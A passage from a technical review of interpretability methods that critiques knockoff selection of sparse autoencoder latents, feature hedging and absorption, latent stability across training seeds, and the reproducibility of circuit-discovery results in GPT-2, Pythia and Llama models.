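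The claim that 75% of the latents are noise doesn't follow from the results. A latent can go unselected because its effect is weak, its copy is too similar or another latent carries the same information. Enkhbayar doesn't report the size of the gap, so it is hard to judge the test's power. The published figures also suggest that some of the unselected latents carry information. If all 383 were null, their W values should average zero or slightly less, since selection removes only large positive values. They average 0.011, with a standard error of about 0.005. This is weak evidence, and it also assumes that the copies are valid.

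Enkhbayar also cites a signal-to-noise ratio of 5.4, which is the mean W of the selected latents divided by the mean absolute W of the others. Some of that ratio comes from the selection itself. Selecting the top quarter of 512 random draws from a normal distribution would give a ratio of about 2.

Null features should have negative W about half the time, and the knockoff method needs these negative values to estimate the number of false selections. Enkhbayar instead interprets latents with strongly negative W as misleading features. A strongly negative value doesn't show that a latent is null, either. Spector and Janson found that features with real effects also often get large negative values when the knockoff copies can reconstruct the originals.

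All the results come from one random seed, so they don't show how many of the 129 latents would reappear with new copies. The only accuracy figure, 77.4%, is for sentences that the classifier was trained on.

Finally, the labels record the sentiment of the reviews, not the language model's behavior, so a latent can help predict them without affecting the model's output. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the selected latents may not be causally important. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that a latent can even predict the model's own output without affecting it. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the output is x₂. A linear probe on x₁ predicts that raising x₁ by 1 will raise the output by 1, but raising x₁ alone has no effect.

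Guo and colleagues also selected latents from four models using a different method designed to control false discoveries, then ablated them one at a time. Among ablations that changed the output, gradients predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, and linear probes in 17–35%. The probes did badly partly because they read only the last token, while many of the selected latents fire only on earlier ones. For those latents, the probe predicts no change, which the researchers count as wrong.

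### Why two draws can select different features

Each set of copies contains random noise, so repeating the procedure on the same data can produce a different list of selected features. Gimenez and Zou drew 200 sets of copies for the same simulated data and found that the standard method selected most of the real features infrequently.

The threshold rule makes this worse when few features matter. Because of the 1 in the numerator, a target of 0.1 requires at least ten selections even if no W is negative. If about ten features matter, one draw may select nearly all of them and the next may select none.

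Gimenez and Zou reduce this minimum by creating several copies of each feature at once. With κ copies, a null feature outscores all of its copies with probability 1/(κ + 1), so for each null that the method selects, there are on average κ nulls where a copy scores highest. The method therefore divides the count of such cases by κ, which lowers the minimum to 1/(qκ), or four features for three copies and q = 0.1. In their simulations, power rose sharply once the number of real features exceeded the minimum.

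Several copies are harder to fit into the same correlation structure, though. With κ copies, the maximum equal gap falls from twice the smallest eigenvalue to (κ + 1)/κ times that eigenvalue. For a pair of features with r = 0.95, using three copies instead of one raises the correlation between each feature and its copies from 0.90 to 0.93. Multiple knockoffs therefore help when few features matter, but they make correlated features slightly harder to separate.

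An obvious alternative is to run the ordinary procedure many times and keep the features that it selects most often, but Gimenez and Zou point out that a simple consensus does not control the false discovery rate. An earlier method based on selection frequencies guarantees a bound only on the expected number of false selections. Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, restore control of the rate by weighting each selection. If a draw with threshold t selects feature j from p candidates, that feature gets an e-value, a measure of evidence, of

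eⱼ = p / (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t)

Features that the draw doesn't select get an e-value of zero. The method then averages each feature's e-values over all the draws and selects the k features with the highest averages, where k is the largest number for which all k averages are at least p/(qk).

If every draw had the same counts as Enkhbayar's, with 129 of 512 latents selected and 11 at or below the negative threshold, each selection would be worth 512/12 = 42.7. For a final list of 129 latents, each latent on the list must average at least 512/(0.1 × 129) = 39.7 across the draws, so it would have to be selected in about 93% of them. Setting a stricter target of 0.05 for the individual draws makes each selection worth more. If each of those draws selected as many latents as the final list contains, being selected in half of the draws would be enough.

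With enough draws, the list depends only on the data, so repeating the analysis on the same sentences gives the same list. New sentences may still favour A over B.

No one seems to have published a replication of the Pythia-70M result, but at least one later paper has used knockoffs on latents. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera compared knockoffs with an ablation test on 89 candidate latents from GPT-2 small, using the task of completing a sentence with the correct name. The ablation test selected six latents at a target rate of 0.05, and Gaussian knockoffs selected none.

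This doesn't show that the Gaussian approximation failed. With a single set of copies, the standard knockoff procedure selects either no latents or at least 20 at a target false discovery rate of 0.05, and either none or at least ten at 0.1. If only about six latents mattered, it would probably select none, even with perfect copies. Khera's method also tests a different hypothesis, that ablating a latent affects the model, and an ablation test can miss a latent that has a substitute.

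### Testing groups of latents

Group knockoffs test whether a group of features, rather than a single feature, adds any information given the features outside the group. If A and B are duplicates that carry information no other feature has, each is null when tested individually, but the group {A, B} is not.

Testing groups also removes the constraint that made the copies so similar to the originals. The researcher now only needs to be able to swap A and B with their copies together, so Ã no longer needs to have correlation r with B. If A and B are uncorrelated with all the other features, their copies can be independent of both A and B. At r = 0.95, the correlation between each feature and its copy then falls from 0.9 to zero. Correlation between groups still reduces power, so the method works best when most of the strong correlations are within groups.

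Selecting a group doesn't show which of its members matter. Controlling the false discovery rate for individual latents also doesn't control it for groups. Candès and colleagues warn about this problem in genetics, where researchers test single variants but report regions of the genome. Suppose a test correctly selects 90 latents from one group and falsely selects ten more, one from each of ten other groups. The false discovery proportion is 10% for latents but 91% for groups, because 10 of the 11 groups are false. To make claims about groups, a researcher has to define them without using the labels and control the error rate for groups directly.

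## Checking whether learned features mean the same thing after retraining

The lasso, stability selection and knockoffs all choose among the latents of one trained autoencoder. Training a second autoencoder on the same activations changes the set of latents to choose from. Some of the original latents may also never have stood for a single feature. Correlation between features only partly explains these problems, and retraining with a new random seed does not reveal all the other causes.

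### How a narrow autoencoder merges correlated features

An autoencoder with fewer latents than the model has features can't give every feature its own latent. If a feature without a latent is correlated with one that has a latent, training tilts the existing latent towards the missing feature, because mixing the two lowers the reconstruction error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes this effect, which gives the paper its title.

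The effect is easy to calculate for a single latent. Let f₁ and f₂ be orthogonal features of length 1, where f₂ fires only alongside f₁. On 30% of inputs f₁ fires alone, on 10% both fire, and on the rest neither does. The latent uses one unit direction l for both encoding and decoding, with no bias. It reconstructs an activation vector x as (l·x)l, which leaves a squared error of |x|² − (l·x)². The average error is lowest when lᵀMl is highest, where M is the second-moment matrix, the average of xxᵀ:

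M = [0.4, 0.1; 0.1, 0.1]

The diagonal entries are the shares of inputs on which f₁ and f₂ fire, and the other two entries are the share on which both fire. The best l is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue. Its angle θ from f₁ satisfies

tan 2θ = (2 × 0.1)/(0.4 − 0.1)

which gives θ = 16.8°. The average squared error is then 0.070, compared with 0.100 for a latent that points exactly along f₁.

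Swapping the two probabilities makes f₁ fire alone on 10% of inputs and together with f₂ on 30%. f₁ is as common as before, but the best direction moves to 40.3°. The latents from the two datasets are 23.4° apart. Their cosine similarity of 0.92 is well above the usual matching threshold of 0.7, so a researcher comparing directions would count them as the same feature.

The two latents would still give different attributions. Suppose the output depends only on f₂. On an input where only f₁ is active, ablating the first latent changes the output by 0.28 and ablating the second changes it by 0.49. Ablating a latent that represented only f₁ would not change it.

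The swap changes the training data but keeps the seed fixed. Two runs with different seeds on the same data would find the same mixture, so the latent would look perfectly stable. In a real autoencoder, the seed may also affect which features get their own latents, and hedging could then add to the differences between runs.

Correlation alone does not cause hedging. When Chanin and colleagues trained small autoencoders with two latents on two features, f₁ and f₂, the autoencoders recovered both features under positive and negative correlation. With only one latent, a strong sparsity penalty prevented hedging when the correlation was weak and positive, because a mixed latent also fires on inputs that contain only f₂, which increases the penalty. The penalty did not prevent hedging when f₂ never fired without f₁, or when the correlation was negative, in which case the latent took on a negative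 component of f₂.

### Absorption, and the trouble with adding latents

Adding latents fixes hedging but can cause another problem, absorption, when one feature implies another. Suppose f₂ again fires only with f₁, and the autoencoder has two latents. If each latent represents one feature, both are active whenever f₂ fires. The autoencoder can use one active latent instead of two by having the second represent f₁ + f₂ and switching the first off. For example, a latent for American cities might fire on most of them but not on New York or Detroit, which have their own latents. Ablating the general latent would then have no effect on a text about New York, even if the model uses the American-city feature there.

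| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| What encourages it | Reconstruction error | Pressure for sparsity |
| Relationship between the features | Any correlation | One fires only if the other does |
| Latents | Only one of the features has a latent | Both have latents |
| Effect | The latent mixes both features, in encoder and decoder alike | The general latent stops firing when the specific one fires |
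| Worse when the autoencoder is | Narrower | Wider |

Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested sets of latents and require each set to reconstruct the input by itself, discourage absorption. But the small inner sets behave like narrow autoencoders and hedge more. Chanin and colleagues reduced the weight on the inner sets so that the two errors partly cancelled. This worked almost perfectly in a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones that fired equally often. When the three fired at different rates, no single weight worked for all of them.

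One test for hedging in language models adds 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continues training. If an old latent had absorbed part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. The test measures how far the old directions move relative to a copy of the autoencoder trained on the same text without the extra latents. The hedging degree is the average distance they move within the space spanned by the new latents, minus the distance they move within the space spanned by 64 random directions.

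At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the hedging degree fell as the autoencoder's width increased from 128 to 65,536 latents. It was far higher at widths of 4,096 and below, and still above zero at 65,536. In a separate case study, a newly added latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most to it responded to the HTML attribute that links to style sheets.

The hedging degree does not measure how much of a latent comes from the wrong feature, and its size depends on how many latents the researcher adds. Random directions may also be too weak a baseline, because new latents and ordinary training drift could both tend to align with the directions in which activations vary most. Some of the measured movement would then be unrelated to hedging.

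### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose's 42% match rate between two seeds was for an autoencoder with 32,768 latents on a small model. When the autoencoder had about 131,000 latents and was trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents had a close counterpart. Both the autoencoder and the model were larger, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of their sizes.

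Differences of about ten percentage points between studies may not mean much. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reported 53% instead of 42% in an earlier write-up of the small-model experiment, with what appears to be the same set-up.

Paulo and Belrose also trained nine autoencoders and found that about 35% of latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each retrained autoencoder, only about 1% would have had no match in any of the eight. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to be learned again. Many latents that aren't learned again are still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its automatic description scored 0.865 for detection, but its cosine similarity with its assigned partner was only 0.10.

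Gerasimov and colleagues measure this difference directly. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. All 96 received the same activations in the same order. Taking one autoencoder as the reference, they estimated the reappearance probability of each of its latents as

p̂ = (number of other autoencoders with a latent at a cosine of at least 0.7) / 95

A latent counts as stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 (at least 91 of the 95) and unstable if p̂ is at most 0.05 (at most four). In this set-up, about 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable, and 38% were in between. The average p̂ was about 0.75, which isn't comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42% because their rule also requires the encoder directions to match.

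A handful of runs is too few to make these distinctions. With four retrained autoencoders, a latent that reappears half of the time has a 6% chance of appearing in all four.

The number of features that meet a criterion can also stay nearly the same after retraining even when the features themselves change. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* counts the latents in an autoencoder that have a match in every larger autoencoder. At a width of 32,768, the share was 48.5% for one seed and 48.8% for another, but only just over half of the latents matched between those two seeds.

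### What makes latents unstable

Hedging is worst in narrow autoencoders, but Paulo and Belrose found fewer matching features between seeds as width increased. Hedging is therefore unlikely to be the main reason why wide autoencoders differ between seeds.

Absorption gets worse with width, and the EleutherAI write-up suggested that different seeds may absorb different concepts. The later paper's results cast doubt on this, because absorption increases when fewer latents are active at once and when training lasts longer, but both changes made seeds agree more. Paulo and Belrose looked for absorption in their autoencoders and found none, though they note that the available test may not suit the feedforward layers they used.

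The effect of width also varies. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features rose from 6% to 47% as width grew from 16,384 to 65,536. In layer 4 of GPT-2, it fell from 22% to 9%.

The type of autoencoder matters more consistently. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero, and BatchTopK applies the same limit across a batch. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several such limits. The older ReLU type instead has an L1 penalty on the size of the activations, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. These are results for GPT-2 at a width of 16,384:

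| Type | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
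| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Within both the ReLU and TopK types of autoencoder, better reconstruction comes with less stability. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, but how stable an autoencoder is at a given level of reconstruction depends on its type. A JumpReLU autoencoder with 93 active latents explains as much variance as a TopK one with 80, and the share of its latents that are unstable is about a third as large. The ReLU autoencoder with 91 active latents reconstructs nearly as well as the TopK one with 32 and has far fewer unstable latents, though it needs almost three times as many active latents.

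Changing the training loss involves a similar trade-off. The usual loss counts errors equally in all directions, so directions in which activations vary little contribute little to it. Giving those directions more weight reduced instability in TopK autoencoders but made reconstruction substantially worse. Pooling latents from several seeds can avoid the trade-off but requires training an autoencoder for each seed.

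More training reduces instability only up to a point, so training on too little data does not fully explain it. In the main TopK set-up, the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, ten times the standard amount, while the stable share was still rising slowly.

### How much the unstable latents matter

Unstable latents in GPT-2 fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so a fair comparison of their importance has to account for frequency. Gerasimov and colleagues set N randomly chosen stable latents to zero in the autoencoder's reconstruction, and separately 4N unstable ones. At those average rates, the unstable group fires about 1.6 times as often as the stable group. Removing the unstable group barely changed the variance explained and only slightly worsened the model's next-token predictions, while removing the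 stable group did much more damage.

Stable and unstable latents also respond to different kinds of text. Substrings, such as "wr" at the start of a word, appear in 39% of automatic descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable latents. Descriptions of stable latents more often refer to phrases and grammatical roles.

These results are good evidence that the average unstable latent has little effect on ordinary text. But a latent that rarely fires can have little effect on average and still determine the output on the few inputs where it does fire. Attribution studies often examine those inputs, so before dismissing an unstable latent, a researcher needs to ablate it and measure the effect on the behaviour being studied.

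Seed stability also reveals a failure that automatic descriptions do not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply over a wide range of matching thresholds. Descriptions of these latents could still get high detection scores, even though the network had learned nothing.

In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, Amirtha Varshini A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) report an extreme case in a trained network. They studied SynFlowNet, which builds candidate drug molecules step by step, and trained autoencoders with 1,024 latents on its 256-dimensional representations of 32,054 molecules. Five seeds gave almost the same reconstruction error, but the latents matched poorly between runs. The average best cosine similarity was 0.237, barely above the 0.214 for random directions, and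 only 0.97% of latents, about ten, had a match above 0.7. Individual runs could still look convincing. In one, separate latents detected iodine, chlorine, bromine and fluorine.

The cause of the poor match is unclear. Each molecule activated 64 latents on average in a space of only 256 dimensions, which leaves many ways to reconstruct the same vector. The sample was also tiny compared with the billion tokens used for GPT-2. The study varied neither factor, so its results don't show whether the poor match comes from a property of the network or from too little data.

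### Many features in few dimensions

Gerasimov and colleagues propose basis ambiguity as an explanation for unstable latents that doesn't involve correlated activations. If several features lie in the same plane, different sets of directions can reproduce the same points. For example, (3, 1) equals 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), but it also equals 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1). Each version uses two active latents and reconstructs the point exactly, so neither is better on reconstruction error or sparsity.

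A test of the idea used synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a shared plane. Each input was the sum of eight features. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly, with reappearance probabilities close to 1. For the 20 features in the plane, the probabilities were only about 0.25, and the corresponding latents matched the true features poorly. These latents' subspaces were still more similar across seeds than chance would predict.

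Rotation within the plane probably doesn't explain the whole result. At a threshold of 0.7, each latent in the plane would match every direction within 45.6° of it, or about a quarter of the circle. Ten latents scattered around the plane would match about 95% of the directions in it. A reappearance probability of 0.25 therefore suggests that many of the learned latents lay partly outside the plane, perhaps because they had mixed in other features.

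In this experiment, the features were unstable even though no two tended to fire together. In the two-latent experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the features were correlated, but the autoencoder recovered both. Correlated activations are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for latents to change between seeds.

In GPT-2, the directions of unstable latents are more concentrated than those of stable latents, but they still spread over some 450 to 500 dimensions, not a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this by effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions a set of directions spreads over. It was 59–65% of the model's 768 dimensions for unstable latents and 80–81% for an equal number of stable latents. The leading directions among one autoencoder's unstable latents also accounted for another autoencoder's unstable latents nearly as well as for its own.

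Part of this overlap could arise because all the autoencoders receive the same activations, which vary more in some directions than in others. This alone could draw latents from different seeds towards the same subspace. Training autoencoders on random data with the same covariance would show how large this effect is. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that although basis ambiguity can produce unstable latents, they haven't shown that it explains all of them. They compare stable and unstable latents by frequency, token diversity and geometry, but not by how strongly their activations correlate with those of other latents.

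These problems call for different tests:

| Problem | Does it need correlated activations? | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Yes | Widen the autoencoder or change the mix of text, and see whether the direction moves |
| Absorption | Yes, with one feature implying the other | Look for inputs that contain the feature but don't activate its latent |
| Basis ambiguity | No | Change the seed, and see whether the latents change while their subspace stays similar |
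| Ambiguous credit between two latents | Yes | Keep the autoencoder, draw new inputs, and ablate the latents separately and together |

In a conference abstract, Gerasimov and colleagues recommend seed stability as a practical filter for faithfulness. It is a reasonable way to remove latents that appear in only one training run. But it won't remove a hedged latent that appears in every run, and it may remove latents that represent a real subspace using arbitrary directions.

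### Repeating the attribution

Most seed studies compare latents' directions or descriptions, but an attribution study must test whether a latent and its counterpart have the same effect on the model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. Li trained five autoencoders in each of three settings, sampled 128 latents from each autoencoder, and matched them one to one with latents in each of the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

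For each pair, Li ablated the original latent and recorded the change δ in the network's output, then separately ablated the match and recorded the change δ′. The output error is

ε = Σ|δ′ − δ|² / Σ|δ|²

summed over 500 images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first.

| Setting | Pairs that pass | Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | Pass rate among those |
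|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half width | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but close directions weren't enough to pass. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 close matches failed. The test is also hard to pass by chance. When Li gave each latent another latent's match, none of the 4,608 pairs passed. In two settings, Li also trained autoencoders on random data with the same covariance as the real activations, and one of 5,120 pairs passed.

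The sample of images can't explain the failures, because almost the same number of pairs passed in each setting on 500 new images (316, 1,045 and 1,783). It is less clear why the settings differ so much. The pass rate was lowest where the most latents were active at once (552 on an average token, compared with 223 and 76), but the settings also differ in network, layer or width.

Li gives a formula that helps to explain why close matches fail. At the layer where the ablation takes place, the same error equals

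1 + m² − 2mcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the latents' activations across the image tokens, and m is the size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. The error is smallest when m = cρ, where it equals 1 − c²ρ². A pair with c = 0.7 therefore has an error of at least 0.51, even if both latents fire on the same tokens. An error of 0.25 or less requires cρ to be at least 0.87. The usual threshold of 0.7 may be adequate for counting related latents, but it is too low to assume that their ablations agree.

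Calculating this error takes little compute because it doesn't involve running the later layers. It wrongly predicted the outcome of the output test for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on encoder and decoder cosines. Li added the error-based test after seeing the main results, but it again did better than the cosine rule on a second sample of latents.

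Agreement at the layer doesn't guarantee agreement at the output. On the first dataset, the two hedged latents from the start of this section have an error of 0.18 at the layer, so they pass. But if the output depends only on f₂, their error at the output is 1.22, which is worse than predicting that the second ablation has no effect. Such cases seem to be rare in practice. Li looked for pairs that passed at only one of the two, and found one that still did so on a third set of images, with an error of 0.178 at the layer and 0.451 at the output.

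Combining latents from the second autoencoder helped little. Li fitted a weighted sum of all of them to reproduce what the original latent adds to the layer, but the number of passes in the three settings rose only from 304 to 345, from 1,057 to 1,104, and from 1,790 to 1,852. Recovering a subspace evidently isn't enough to recover a latent's effect, because the activations have to agree as well as the directions.

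Matching individual latents is a strict test that some claims don't require. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026) studied networks trained to solve physics equations, with three seeds for the network and three for the autoencoder. In each run, they ablated whichever of the autoencoder's 512 latents correlated best with a physical quantity, such as the position of a shock wave. This tests whether each autoencoder contains some latent for the quantity, which can be true even if the selected latents point in different directions. The selected latents correlated far better with their quantities than with shuffled versions. But this comparison is too easy, because shuffling destroys the smoothness of a physical field, and two unrelated smooth fields can correlate strongly by chance.

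Another option is to compare the output words associated with each latent. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) explains why a language model scores one word above another by finding groups of related words in its output vocabulary. It tests whether these groups recur across autoencoders trained from three seeds on Qwen3.5-2B. A third run recovered 72–75% of the words that two runs agreed on, compared with under 2% for unrelated word pairs. In the narrower setting, taking each word's nearest neighbours recovered 43%, so the autoencoder improved recovery substantially. However, the 72–75% figure excludes words on which the first two runs disagreed, and the full groups varied more.

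The comparison closest to circuit analysis is between attribution graphs, which estimate how much each latent in one layer affects each latent in the next. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained TopK autoencoders on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M from six seeds and tried to reconstruct one seed's graph from another's. On a scale where an empty graph scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1, matching latents one to one scored 0.22, while writing each latent as a combination of a few latents from the other seed scored 0.57. Only a fifth of the decoder directions needed just one counterpart, so matching latents individually makes the graphs look more different than they are.

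This gain is much larger than the one in the vision study, but the tasks differ. A graph score adds up partial agreement over many connections, while the ablation test counts a latent only if its effect is close enough to pass.

Published graphs usually show only active latents, which lowers agreement a lot. Each of these autoencoders keeps 32 of its 16,384 latents active at a time. On the active part of one seed's graph, the combinations scored 0.85 when the other seed's graph kept all its latents, but 0.47 when it kept only its active ones. The drop was similar for two autoencoders that had the same random start but were trained on their data in a different order, so the random start isn't the only source of disagreement.

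Li traces most of the loss to latents just below the cutoff. Restoring the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop, while restoring a random 10% recovered 11%. The closest 10% contains about 1,600 latents, 50 times as many as are active, so raising the limit on active latents slightly might not help much. A researcher comparing graphs from two seeds can avoid part of the problem by comparing the scores of all latents before discarding the inactive ones.

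## Checking whether a circuit survives new data, prompts and settings

Researchers can compare two circuits connection by connection, without the matching step that autoencoder latents require, because a model's attention heads and feedforward layers keep their positions from one analysis to the next. Studies from 2025 and 2026 repeated circuit analyses with new samples, settings and wording, and often found different circuits. Few tested whether correlated or redundant components caused the differences.

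### From scores to a circuit

Most methods for finding circuits treat the model as a graph. Each attention head and feedforward layer is a node, and an edge connects two nodes if the second reads what the first wrote to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Score every edge on every input. The exact score is the change in the output when the edge carries its value from a corrupted input.
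2. Average each edge's scores over the inputs.
3. Keep the edges with the largest averages, ignoring the sign.
4. Remove any edge left without a connection to the input or the output.

Exact scoring runs the model twice per edge for each input, which comes to about 65 million runs for 1,000 inputs on GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids this by using gradients to estimate all the scores at once. EAP-IG refines EAP by averaging each gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs.

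A small change in the scores is more likely to change the circuit when many edges lie near the cutoff. Suppose an edge's score has a standard deviation of half its mean, and the researcher averages the score over a sample of 100 inputs. If the true average is 2% above the cutoff, the edge drops out in about 35% of samples. If it is 20% above, the edge almost never drops out. With 10,000 inputs, both edges would almost always stay in the circuit.

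The fourth step can amplify the change. Suppose a head affects the output only through a chain of three edges that score 0.9, 0.51 and 0.8, and the cutoff is 0.50. If the middle score falls to 0.49, the circuit loses all three edges.

### New samples of the same prompts

Méloux and colleagues tested three tasks: completing a sentence with the correct name, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and giving a year later than the one in the prompt. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B's instruction-tuned version.

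In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across inputs was typically about half the mean. For EAP scores, it was often larger than the mean. Méloux and colleagues conclude that each edge has a low signal-to-noise ratio. That is true for a single input, but averaging over 100 inputs makes the noise ten times smaller, so these figures alone don't show that circuits will be unstable.

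Redundancy could explain some of the extra variation in the EAP scores. If the output is max(a, b), for example, the gradient credit can switch between A and B from one input to the next. If A receives the credit on half of the inputs, the standard deviation of A's score equals its mean. The study doesn't check whether the edges with the most variable scores have substitutes.

Méloux and colleagues then ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples of each dataset, on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits:

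| Model | Task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Names | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 small | Agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Names | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Years | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Names | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
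| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Years | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| **Mean** | | **0.56** | **0.79** | **0.80** |

If two circuits of equal size have a Jaccard index of 0.56, they share about 72% of their edges; at 0.80, they share about 89%. The gap between bootstrapping and paraphrasing is even wider on the five rows that have both figures, where the bootstrap mean is 0.43.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. But a new dataset has as much sampling noise as a bootstrap sample of the same size, so the two tests should give similar results. The bootstrap circuits also matched the full model less closely. For the name task in Llama-3.2-1B, they disagreed with it on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets. The tests may have used datasets or circuits of different sizes, in which case the table doesn't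 show whether resampling or rewording changes a circuit more.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only the circuit for GPT-2 small on the agreement task reaches this threshold, and it seems to consist of a single edge. The threshold is harder to meet for small circuits. Replacing one edge out of seven lowers the index to 0.75, while replacing 111 edges out of 1,000 only lowers it to 0.8.

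Better scoring can remove some of the instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, replace the integrated gradients in EAP-IG with a score called conductance. Both methods move the input from its corrupted version to its clean one in K steps and measure the slope of the output at each step:

integrated gradients = [(a_K − a₀)/K] · Σ slope_k

conductance = Σ slope_k · (a_{k+1} − a_k)

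Integrated gradients treat the activation as if it changed by the same amount at every step, and conductance uses the actual changes. Suppose an activation rises by 1/3, then by 1, then by 1/3, and the output rises with it one for one except in the middle step, when it doesn't respond. The output therefore rises by 2/3, which is also the conductance. Integrated gradients multiply the total change of 5/3 by the average slope of 2/3 and get 10/9. A second edge that steadily adds 1 to the output scores 1 under both methods. Integrated gradients therefore rank the first edge higher, although patching the second has a larger effect. (The paper prints the two scores as 10/3 and 3 because it omits a division by 3, but the order is the same.)

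Wu and colleagues prove that conductance ranks edges by the size of their patching effects when the output is a sum of separate branches, one for each edge. Their theorem doesn't cover redundant functions such as max(a, b). If a stays slightly larger than b at every step, conductance gives a all the credit, as integrated gradients do.

The test compared circuits found from four subsets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000, using the same three tasks and four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Circuits based on conductance overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more. Both methods used the same models and prompts, so the improvement must come from the scoring, which is good evidence that the approximation causes some of the instability. The theorem doesn't fully explain the result, though, because it concerns the order of the scores and not how much they vary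 between samples.

### New settings

Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits from seven configurations on each task, using the most typical circuit as the reference. Some Jaccard indices fell below 0.1, partly because the circuits differed in size. The numbers of shared edges below are calculated from the published sizes and indices.

| Model and task | Edges in reference circuit | Edges in other circuit | Shared edges | Jaccard index |
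|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, years | 28 | 16 | 16 | 0.571 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, years | 28 | 10 | 3 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, names | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.071 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, names | 7 | 448 | 7 | 0.016 |

In the first and last rows, the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. The last row has the lowest index, but its two circuits don't conflict on any of the seven edges.

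The second and third rows show real disagreement. In the second, the researchers replaced the sum over inputs with the median and also changed the type of patching. The median measures something different from the sum, because an edge that matters on only 40% of inputs can have a median score of zero. In the third, the two circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of inputs, so the comparison shows little about whether the task has several valid circuits.

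The effect of settings on the circuit is also limited. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for the year task in GPT-2 small, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of the 330 circuits. About half of those 464 edges appeared in at least a tenth of the circuits.

The order in which ACDC, an older method, visits edges is the setting that bears most directly on redundancy. ACDC starts at the output, works backwards and deletes each edge whose removal barely changes the model's predictions. If two edges can replace each other, it deletes whichever comes first and has to keep the other. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed only the order of heads within each layer. On the name task, the circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every run.

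The data, model and threshold were the same, so sampling noise can't explain the difference. Redundancy probably explains much of it. Some may come from how ACDC measures changes in the predictions, because an edge's measured effect can depend on how many others it has already removed. Testing the edges that replaced each other would settle this.

### New wording

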